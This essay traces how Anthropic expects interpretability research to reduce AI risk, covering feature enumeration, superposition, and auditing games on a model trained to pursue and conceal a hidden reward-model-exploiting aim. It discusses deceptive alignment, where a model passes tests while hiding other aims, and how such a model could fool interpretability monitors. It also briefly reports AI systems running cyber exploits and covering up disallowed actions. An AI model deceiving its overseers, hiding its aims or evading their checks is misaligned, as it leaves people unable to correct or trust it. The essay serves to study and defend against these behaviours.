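# How Anthropic expects interpretability research to reduce AI risk: from listing every feature to the 2027 goal

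## What Anthropic has said interpretability is for, 2019 to 2025

Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, has an Interpretability team that studies what happens inside large language models. Anthropic describes this work as "a foundation for AI safety". For most of its history, the team has practised mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a neural network into parts and steps that people can understand. Chris Olah, who founded the team, began this line of research at Google and continued it at OpenAI before leaving with colleagues to start Anthropic.

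Understanding a model does not by itself make anyone safer, so the case for interpretability needs a theory of change, which is an account of the steps by which work will lead to its intended result. Since 2019 Olah, and later Anthropic, have offered several such theories, not all with the same expected benefits. The main ones appear in a 2019 post about Olah's views, a March 2023 company statement, and an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

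### Basic concepts

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from earlier neurons, multiplies them by weights that are fixed once training ends, and passes on a single number, its activation, which changes with the input.

Programmers write ordinary software as source code, which a compiler turns into a binary file that a machine can run. Olah explains in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that training a network goes straight from an objective to finished weights, without producing anything like source code. Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply the missing code. In Olah's comparison, the weights correspond to the binary, the activations to the state of a running program, and the features to its variables.

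A feature is a property or concept that a network represents internally, such as a curve, a car or the state of Texas. Olah admits that he has no compelling definition; he leans towards "a fundamental unit of the neural network's computation" but cannot make that precise. He does not want to restrict the term to properties that humans understand, since a network may have concepts that people lack. A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a computation. For example, one vision network contains a car detector that responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from language. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

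In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features overlap and interfere with each other, and a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things. Networks can work this way because most features are rarely active at the same time. In small test networks, for example, five features can share a two-dimensional space.

Researchers separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, according to Amodei, who also says that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

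### The 2019 account

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes Olah's thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote the post while Olah was leading OpenAI's Clarity team, and warned readers that it was his own interpretation. Olah replied in the comments that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views", and gave much of the credit to colleagues. The post lists four ways interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance.

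The top use was auditing. Before releasing a model, its developers would use every interpretability tool they had to check whether it had learned what they intended. If it had instead learned a dangerous proxy, a goal that matched the intended one in training but differed from it elsewhere, they could discard the model and train another. Hubinger called this a mulligan, the golf term for a free second shot. The Clarity team measured its progress with an auditing game, in which one researcher plants a problem in a network and another must find it. For instance, the first might make an image classifier label any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. The second then had to diagnose the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's errors. Olah hoped that tools that could reliably catch planted faults would also catch faults nobody had planted. Anthropic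 has since run such games on language models.

Hubinger wrote that the second chance helps as long as the AI "isn't actively trying to deceive your interpretability tools". In that case, he expected auditing to help quite a lot with ordinary failures such as learned proxies.

Deliberate design came next. Machine-learning researchers mostly improve models by trial and error against benchmarks. Olah hoped that better tools would let them build from an understanding of why a model works, and so foresee where it fails. He also expected researchers' habits to change. In his analogy, people who have only seen bridges made of piled-up wood may see nothing wrong with a bigger pile, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they notice when one is missing. This understanding can also speed up AI development, a drawback Olah accepted because he expected the benefits to be larger. Trial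 and error can also be hard to improve on. In a comment on the post, Olah described how his team had studied a vision network and worked out where extra neurons might improve its handling of three-dimensional shape, while someone else had got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other changes.

The next route was feedback on a model's process. Trainers usually reward a model for its outputs, but with good enough tools they could also reward how it reached them. Olah and his co-authors had already warned, in a passage Hubinger quoted, that training a model to look right through a particular interface may only make it look right.

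The last was microscope AI, a model that people inspect for what it has learned instead of letting it act in the world. (Olah credited the term to a colleague, Nick Cammarata.) Developers would train a model to predict some data, study its internals with interpretability tools, and use what they found to inform their own decisions. Microscope AI differs from an oracle, which people consult for answers, because its value lies in the model's internals. Olah's example was Google Translate, which translates sentences when used as an oracle. Using it as a microscope would give people access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the network.

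Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, systems that take actions themselves, so he put most of his hopes in the other routes. He largely agreed with the essayist Gwern, who argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system that only computes, and needs humans to approve and execute every action, will be less intelligent, less efficient and worth less money than one that acts and learns from acting. A developer who kept to microscopes would therefore fall behind one who built agents. Hubinger thought this might be avoided if the field turned away from agents, or if the leading group of developers was far enough ahead to take the slower path. Early experience gave the idea of microscopes little support. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan observed that Go players had learned a good deal from watching strong programs play, but he knew of no new Go knowledge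 that anyone had extracted from the programs' internals.

Anthropic has since used the word "microscope" in another sense. In March 2025, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* presented new methods for following a model's internal steps. Anthropic calls this approach an "AI microscope", a metaphor from neuroscience, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*. This microscope is a tool for studying the model, whereas in the 2019 sense the model itself is the microscope, and people use it to study the world. The newer tools draw diagrams called attribution graphs, which *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says "(partially)" reveal how a model arrived at an output. Developers can use these tools on an agent as readily as on anything else.

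All four routes assumed that very thorough interpretability is possible, a belief of Olah's that many people in AI safety did not share. He imagined a kind of reverse compiler whose output would be readable and faithful to the network, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. He also expected interpretability to become easier for a while as models improved. He thought weaker networks lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the less capable AlexNet. He expected the trend to reverse somewhere around human-level performance, as models began to use concepts that were still crisp but alien to people. Filan found this evidence weak, because a network may use human-like concepts that researchers still cannot recover from its weights, just as neuroscientists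 struggle to recover familiar human concepts from the wiring of a brain.

### The argument of 2023

Four years later, the case for interpretability had become part of Anthropic's strategy. *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, describes three kinds of scenario, based on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are already largely sufficient. In pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced systems. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic wrote that in "medium-hard scenarios", towards the difficult end of this middle range, success at interpretability "seems like our best bet".

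Why there? The reasoning starts from the limits of testing, and it goes in four steps.

1. Anthropic is developing training methods that it hopes will produce well-behaved models. If they work, the models will appear aligned, that is, they will appear to have the aims their developers intended, even on very hard tests. These include "honeypots", situations that deliberately tempt a model to misbehave.
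2. Such a clean record fits two opposite situations. The model may really have the intended aims. Or it may be a case of deceptive alignment, behaving well under test because it recognises the test, while having other aims.
3. Further tests of behaviour do not help, because both models pass them. A very good situation and a very bad one look the same from outside.
4. The two models must nevertheless differ inside, in the computation that leads to the good behaviour. Researchers who could read that computation could tell them apart. Anthropic judged this "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability".

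The third step can be stated exactly using probability. After a model passes a test, the odds that it is deceptive equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the probability that a deceptive model passes to the probability that an aligned one does. When both probabilities are close to 1, so is the ratio, and the testers learn almost nothing from the pass. The same calculation applies to interpretability. If a scan never flags an aligned model but misses half of all deceptive ones, the ratio is one half, so a clean result only halves the odds of deception. The argument therefore shows that a good internal test would be very useful, but not whether anyone can build one.

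Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet". It hoped for something like a code review, in which programmers read code to find faults before it is used. A review of a model would "either identify unsafe aspects or else provide strong guarantees of safety". A guarantee requires far more understanding, because the review must miss nothing relevant, whereas finding one dangerous mechanism is useful even if most of the network remains obscure. Such a guarantee is the goal of enumerative safety, the idea that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers show that certain harmful behaviours cannot occur. Anthropic's evidence in 2023 was modest by either standard. Researchers had found interpretable circuits in vision models and small language models, along with a mechanism that seemed to account for much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

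In the 2019 account, Hubinger expected auditing to work only on models that were not deceiving the interpretability tools. Anthropic now made deceptive models a principal target, calling the ability to recognise deceptive alignment "one of the most valuable things interpretability research could produce".

The two positions can both be right only if fooling a test and fooling an interpretability tool are separate skills. A model might fool every behavioural test while its internal representations still revealed its aims, and interpretability tools would then detect what the tests missed. But a model capable enough to recognise a test might also come to represent its aims in a form that the tools misread, either because it planned to or because training happened to favour that form. The limit of 2019 would then apply again. *Core views* gives no argument about which outcome to expect.

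### Amodei's essay and the 2027 goal

Amodei's essay appeared on 24 April 2025, according to *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025). It starts from the fact that developers do not know precisely why their models do what they do. Amodei credits Olah with the saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Talking to a model is a poor way to find out whether it deceives people, and Amodei likens it to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

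Amodei's long-run aim is a "brain scan" of a state-of-the-art model that would very likely find many kinds of issues, including tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards), and the model's overall cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would alternate between scanning and training, as a doctor alternates between imaging and medication. Amodei thought formal tests of this kind would likely be a key part of how Anthropic clears its most capable models for release. The results would then be natural evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

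In a footnote, Amodei writes that he wants interpretability to be the test set for alignment. Machine-learning researchers keep a test set separate from the training data because a model's score on data it has trained on is a poor measure of how it handles new data. Developers should therefore, he argues, be very hesitant to train a production model on what interpretability tools reveal, since that would destroy the tools' value as an independent check. They should also avoid consulting the results too often during one training run, because each adjustment leaks a little information about the test into the model. So in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive advised against using interpretability for feedback on process in production models. Olah had ranked that use third in 2019, though he and his co-authors worried about it for much the same reason.

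The essay also gives interpretability a political use. *Core views* had said that in a pessimistic scenario Anthropic's role would be to gather evidence and sound the alarm. Amodei wrote that there was not yet any truly compelling evidence of danger from autonomous AI, and that interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun", since researchers could catch a model in the middle of a deceitful computation. His description of the evidence is now out of date. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) acknowledges that by December 2026 Claude and other systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions.

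Amodei predicts in the essay that interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), and says he "would bet strongly" on this on the current trajectory. Anthropic also has "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems' by 2027". The headline of Gülen's report, about decoding AI by 2027, conflates this goal with the prediction.

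Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before the full diagnostic. He called this a race and wanted other companies to put more into interpretability. He also wanted governments to restrict chip exports to China, partly so that democracies could use some of their lead to wait for the science. The 2027 goal makes most sense as a partial diagnostic to use until the full one is ready.

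It is unclear what would count as meeting the 2027 goal. "Reliably" might refer to the share of faulty models a scan catches or the share of sound ones it wrongly flags, and Amodei's essay gives no figure for either. "Most" presupposes a total, but nobody knows how many problems a released model has. People can be sure what a team missed only in an auditing game, where the organisers planted the problem themselves. It is also unclear how much of the detection must come from interpretability. In the auditing exercise Amodei cites, several teams found the planted problem, but only some of them used interpretability tools productively.

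"Problems" is the vaguest word of all, because the brain scan is meant to cover everything from power-seeking to gaps in ability. A method that detected nine common kinds of fault but missed deceptive alignment would, by a simple count, detect most problems, yet it would fail at the task that justified the 2023 bet.

The date is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" can mean before the year begins or during it. If it means before, Anthropic had four weeks left when Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that the team had shifted its priorities from the long-term project of fully understanding models towards present-day safety work.

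## Whether a complete list of features could rule out harmful behaviour

Enumerative safety is the hope of ruling out certain harms by listing every feature in a model, and it was the safety rationale for the long-term project of fully understanding models. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) called it the most promising path they saw to saying that a network will not behave in certain harmful ways. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described it as a "north star" for the team's research, but warned that it had "a significant chance of not working".

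### From all inputs to all features

Machine-learning researchers usually make claims about averages. They draw inputs from some distribution D, measure the model's loss (a score for its errors), and show that the expected loss is low:

E[loss(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

Safety researchers want a different kind of claim:

for every input x, the model does not deliberately deceive anyone on x.

A low average does not establish this. A model that deceives on one input in a billion has an almost perfect average, and a test on a million random inputs would miss the deception 99.9% of the time. After release, the model also receives inputs unlike anything in D. Testing every input is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens. Olah suggested that perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, which would make the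 problem slightly easier, but he thought it very unclear how to define "deliberate" formally.

Features offer a way around the problem. A model has the same weights whatever the input, so everything it does should come from one large but finite set of features and connections. A researcher who could check the whole set would have indirectly covered every input, including those nobody had thought to try. Elhage and colleagues describe this as having a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of the network's computation.

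Elhage and colleagues explain in a footnote why the simplest check, confirming that the list contains no feature for deception, is the wrong one. A model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour; for example, it needs the concept of a scam to warn people about scams. The researchers hoped instead for claims of the form "no deception feature takes part in circuits X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z might be the circuits that determine what the model tells its user.

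The argument needs four premises:

- Features are the right units, so that everything the model computes is a matter of features acting on each other.
- Researchers can find all of them.
- Researchers can read the connections between them.
- Someone looking at a harmful circuit would recognise it as harmful.

### Five features in two dimensions

In a network without superposition, each feature could have its own neuron, and listing the neurons would list the features. Elhage and colleagues studied the harder case, with superposition, using a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features are usually active, the network represents the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. When they are rarely active, it can keep all five by arranging them as a pentagon.

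The features, labelled A to E, are arranged in order around the pentagon. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity (a standard measure of how far two directions agree) is 0.31. Features that are not neighbours have a similarity of −0.81. If, for illustration, B stood for deceiving the user, and its neighbours A and C for stage magic and poker, a monitor that checks activations for similarity to B would read 0.31 when only the stage magic feature was active.

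The network can correct for this by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. The correction can fail when two features are active at once. If stage magic and poker (A and C) are both active, deception (B) reads 0.62 while they read only 0.19 each. After the subtraction, deception is the only feature left, although it was never active. Deception can also be missed when it is active. If it is active together with D, two places along, it reads 0.19 and the correction sets it to zero.

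Such errors are rare. If each feature is active on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, a given pair is active together on one input in a million. Accepting these errors makes sense when the goal is low average loss, but not when the goal is a claim about every input, because they occur on unusual combinations of features, which ordinary testing covers least.

Superposition also prevents researchers from identifying one feature's direction, removing it and searching what remains for the next. In the pentagon, for example, removing B's direction squashes the other four features onto a single line.

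One way to avoid this problem is to train models without superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought this was achievable but would make models much less capable for their size, since superposition may let a model act as if it had many more neurons than it does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tested a related idea by training language models with most weights set to zero. Their circuits were unusually easy to understand, but these models also lost capability, and it remained difficult to scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The main alternative is to take an ordinary model and recover its features after training, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

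### How much of the list researchers have

Amodei's figures of some 30 million features found and perhaps a billion in even a small model imply that the list was about 3% complete at best. The billion is a guess, and a larger model would presumably have more. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reports that the team had trained tools with tens of millions of features and worried that it would ultimately need billions.

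A list of features can be useful without being complete, but one that covers only 3% of a model provides almost no reassurance. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model contains a harmful circuit, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that they never overlook one in the part they search. If they search 3% of the model and find nothing, the chance falls to 9.7%, whereas if they search 97% and find nothing, it falls to about 0.3%.

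Equal likelihood is also an optimistic assumption, because the missing features are probably not a random sample. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about people who are mentioned less than once in a million tokens. A sparse autoencoder learns from activations that researchers collect on a sample of text, so it is less likely to learn a feature that is seldom active in that text, and it cannot learn one that is never active there. A feature that responds only to some rare opportunity to do harm would be among the last that researchers found. The list therefore still depends on a distribution of text, and enumeration was supposed to remove that limitation.

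The known features leave part of each activation unexplained. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the original activations at one point in a model with the output of a leading sparse autoencoder usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. The conversion to computing power is rough, and the autoencoders were those of 2024. Bushnaq's other point is less dated: capturing only half of a model's features, or a tenth, might raise its loss by just a small fraction of a unit, so a very incomplete list can still score well. Even a perfect reconstruction would not be enough, because the features might still be impossible to interpret. The original neurons reconstruct the activations perfectly, but researchers turned to autoencoders because they could not make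 sense of the neurons.

### Reading the connections

Even with a complete list of features, researchers would still have to work out which features act on which. Superposition causes a second problem here. The layers of a language model pass information through a shared channel, the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the connections between features overlap in it just as the features do.

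The pentagon network's only task is to copy each feature from input to output, so an accurate diagram would have five arrows, each from a feature to itself. But there are 25 effective weights between features, called virtual weights. Five do the copying, and the other 20 are by-products of fitting five features into two dimensions. Someone who took those 20 at face value would conclude that stage magic promotes deception. Olah and colleagues call them interference weights and think they "may be the fundamental bottleneck" to understanding whole models.

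Olah and colleagues also suggest that alignment researchers may be able to ignore interference weights. These weights are essentially noise, which training did not favour, whereas a model's aims should show up in the real weights. The suggestion is plausible for aims, though they say they are not fully convinced. Ignoring interference weights is harder to justify for a claim about every input, because these weights do affect what the model computes. One hypothesis holds that they help to cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

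Separating the two kinds of weight takes a lot of computation. With 30 million features on each side, there are about 900 trillion virtual weights to sort. Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson therefore tried it on a very small model in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). The model had one layer and 2.9 million parameters, which expanded to about 331 million virtual weights. In one example, from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the largest weight on the direct path from input to output after the token "IN" promoted "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text, but other paths overrode it.

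Turner and colleagues then scored every weight by its average effect on the model's output. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, against a training loss of about 3.3, and nearly all of the most effective weights were useful. These results are encouraging, but nearly half of the weights they sampled helped the model on average, so a model with a single layer still has tens of millions to interpret. They concluded that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient", and that progress probably depends on finding better units than the features they used.

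The scores also pose a problem for enumerative safety because they are averages over about 537 million tokens of training text. A circuit that acted only in very rare circumstances would score close to zero, and researchers would discard it along with the noise.

Attribution graphs avoid much of this trouble by tracing only what happens on one prompt. In March 2025, Anthropic said that reading a graph took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Faster reading would help, but each graph would still cover only one input, and the aim was to cover all inputs.

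### Recognising a harmful circuit

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a critic of interpretability as a safety strategy, objected in 2023 that no feature is dangerous in itself, and that danger comes from how features combine. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that only recognises guns. Elhage and colleagues had anticipated this by asking for claims about circuits, so the objection does not refute their version. But checking circuits is much harder than checking features, because there are far more possible circuits and someone has to specify in advance what a harmful one looks like. Nobody has done this for deliberate deception.

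Even the description of a single feature can mislead. In an experiment published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when they altered its strength. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed to be about blue, and the researchers told them apart by inspecting them more closely. A reviewer who read only the descriptions could easily have picked the wrong feature.

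The number of features is also a problem, since reading a billion labels at one per second would take 32 years. Olah hoped that features fall into organised families, as the entries in a large database do, so that a person who understood a family's pattern would not need to study each member. Vision networks have families of curve detectors that differ only in orientation, and some language models appear to have neurons for "token X in language Y", one for each combination. The evidence came mostly from vision networks, because superposition hides such patterns in language models. Families would make a model easier to understand, but a safety reviewer most needs to find the features that depart from their family's pattern, and a guarantee would require knowing that there are none.

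AI could also read the list. Olah thought there was a significant chance that this would be very important, but he preferred human analysis where possible. If AI audits AI, people have to decide whether to trust the auditor, and many ways of dealing with that problem would make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

### The 2026 dispute over neurons

The argument so far depends on superposition being real and widespread, which Nick Cammarata disputed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the circuit that introduced the idea, in which a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks that he and Olah misread it, since nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from those neurons. He also retrained the vision network InceptionV1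 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, and the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and warns that the numbers depend on how one counts weak activations and what counts as a single job.

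Other studies support this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its loss rose by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Simulating a neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They found that facts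 are spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

This would help enumeration in one important way, because a model has a known number of neurons, so the list is complete from the start. There would also be much less reason to accept the estimate of a billion hidden features, since it depends on the idea that networks pack in many more features than they have neurons. The remaining task would be to understand the neurons, and 96 to 98% is a far better position than 3%.

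Even if most neurons can be understood, that would not guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2 to 4% leaves 40,000 to 80,000 that nobody understands, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions. Neurons are also only part of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but still expects something like superposition in the residual stream. If so, interference weights remain a problem even if the neurons are easy to interpret. The stray connection from "IN" to "utions", for example, was between ordinary tokens and did not involve autoencoder features.

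In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons that a model needed on each token fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Tracing a computation in a larger model would therefore mean following more parts. The 2.9% rise in loss is again an average over ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) contrasts such results with one of the field's original purposes, anticipating what models do in unexpected situations.

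A separate challenge concerns directions, the other candidate for the basic unit. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that made a model do four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced one task but produced an unrelated task when added together. A list that gave each direction one meaning would have missed both effects. Because the vectors were trained to have these effects, the results show that models can respond to directions in this way, but not how often they ordinarily do.

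### Proving a negative

In 2025 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued that interpretability will probably not give highly reliable protection against deceptive AI, though he used to believe it would. He first disputed the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception in advanced models. He later added a correction, saying that on a closer reading Amodei's essay does not explicitly make that claim. Anthropic's 2023 statement had come closer to making it.

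Nanda's central complaint is that people hold interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural tests. They see that behavioural tests can never rule out deception and conclude that they need interpretability, without asking whether interpretability can rule it out either. He doubts that it can, because current tools miss things and there is no ground truth to show how much. Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and partly learned patterns. Someone who finds no deceptive circuit cannot tell whether the circuit is absent or the search was too shallow. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough, or 99.99%.

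One reply is that the tools will improve. Nanda grants that he is forecasting research and is not very confident in his forecast. He allows that large numbers of capable AI researchers might make breakthroughs or inspect every feature in detail. That would ease the problem of scale, but it would again raise Olah's question of whether the auditor can be trusted.

The better reply is that interpretability can be useful without guaranteeing that a model has no harmful behaviour. Finding one deceptive circuit is much easier than showing that there are none, and Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to find one. He would use it as one imperfect safeguard among several, because it may catch what behavioural tests miss. He guesses that important capabilities such as deception belong to the clean part of a model, where a search has a reasonable chance of finding them.

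## Tests on models with deliberately planted problems

In an auditing game, the organisers plant a problem in a model and check the auditors' findings against it. They couldn't score a search of an ordinary model this way, because nobody knows which harmful mechanisms it contains. Researchers call a model with a planted problem a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments.

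### From image classifiers to a hidden objective

In the image-classifier game from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the auditor could use only interpretability tools, so any success was due to those tools.

Anthropic applied the auditing game to language models in March 2025, when Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They also let auditors question the model and let some teams search its training data. This made the test more realistic, because a developer auditing its own model would have the same options, but it also made it harder to tell which method had uncovered the hidden objective.

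Marks and colleagues planted a fault subtler than a wrong label when they gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model may learn to exploit those mistakes instead of helping its user.

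*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two training stages that gave the model this aim. The first stage trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented paper from the University of Oxford. The invented paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that include chocolate, and others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that it was doing so.

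To win, a team had to discover the aim behind the model's odd behaviours. Noticing one of the behaviours, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, was not enough. Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to draw out the hidden aim.

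This was a good result for auditing but a less clear one for interpretability. The winning teams all had both the weights and the data, so comparing them with the fourth team doesn't show how much each helped. Later evidence suggests that the data mattered a great deal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the interpretability tools that helped auditors win this game did so by letting them trace the odd behaviour to the training data behind it.

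Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic automated the game by using an AI agent as the auditor, and their results support the same conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that the agent could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data, including the invented Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on text that did not include them. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. That is a serious limitation, because a harmful aim that arises by accident may not come from any such documents.

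### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is an attempt to read the aim from the model itself. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a single activation from the target and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation.

The method has to get around the fact that nobody knows what an activation really represents, so there are no correct explanations to train on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reconstruction as a substitute. If h is the activation, V the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, training tries to minimise the average of

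‖h − R(V(h))‖².

A text that allows a close reconstruction must carry much of the information in the activation. Training has two phases:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be tracking at the point where each one stops. The verbaliser learns to write these descriptions from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
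2. The two models then train together. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of the texts it receives.

NLAs score about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first phase and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

The formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the first phase, the text became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished NLAs for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

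A bigger problem is that the explanations often make false claims about the text the target was reading, and the rate of false claims did not fall during training. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims are more reliable when they concern broad themes rather than details, or when they recur over several neighbouring tokens. But researchers established these rules of thumb on claims they could check against the passage, and auditors mostly want to know about the model's reasoning, which they can't check that way.

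### How automated auditors performed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the model with the hidden reward-model aim. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no information about the original game. It questioned the target, used the tools available in that run, and submitted a report, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded. This time the researchers trained both the NLA and a competing sparse autoencoder on general text, without the Oxford documents.

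According to Anthropic, the agent found the hidden aim in 12 to 15% of runs when it had an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found text that described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases".

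So NLAs made success at least four times as likely, without the documents that earlier successes had depended on. But the agent still failed in at least 85% of runs, so a clean report is weak evidence that a model has no such aim. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has an aim like this one, and the auditor finds such aims 13% of the time and never reports one that isn't there, one clean report lowers the chance only to 8.8%.

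The results also depended on which training data the agent could search. When it could search all of it, an NLA again raised its success rate. When it had only the data from the first stage, which included the Oxford documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found those documents almost immediately. The NLA was no help then, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it almost a distraction. Agents with only the first-stage data did better than agents with all the data, because the latter tended to assume that the fault came from later training and searched there.

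The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any of these conditions. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found, but they helped it identify what the habits had in common.

The choice of layer probably helped the NLA. It read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and trying several would take a lot of compute. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the second phase of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

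Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. The change was reasonable, and two of the researchers checked the grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand. But because of this change, and because Bricken and colleagues used a different auditor, the two groups' scores are not directly comparable.

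### Comparing neurons before and after finetuning

Auditors can also work without training an interpreter. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) build on their finding that single neurons are easier to understand than the work on superposition had suggested. They compared each neuron in a finetuned model (one trained further for some purpose) with the same neuron in the original.

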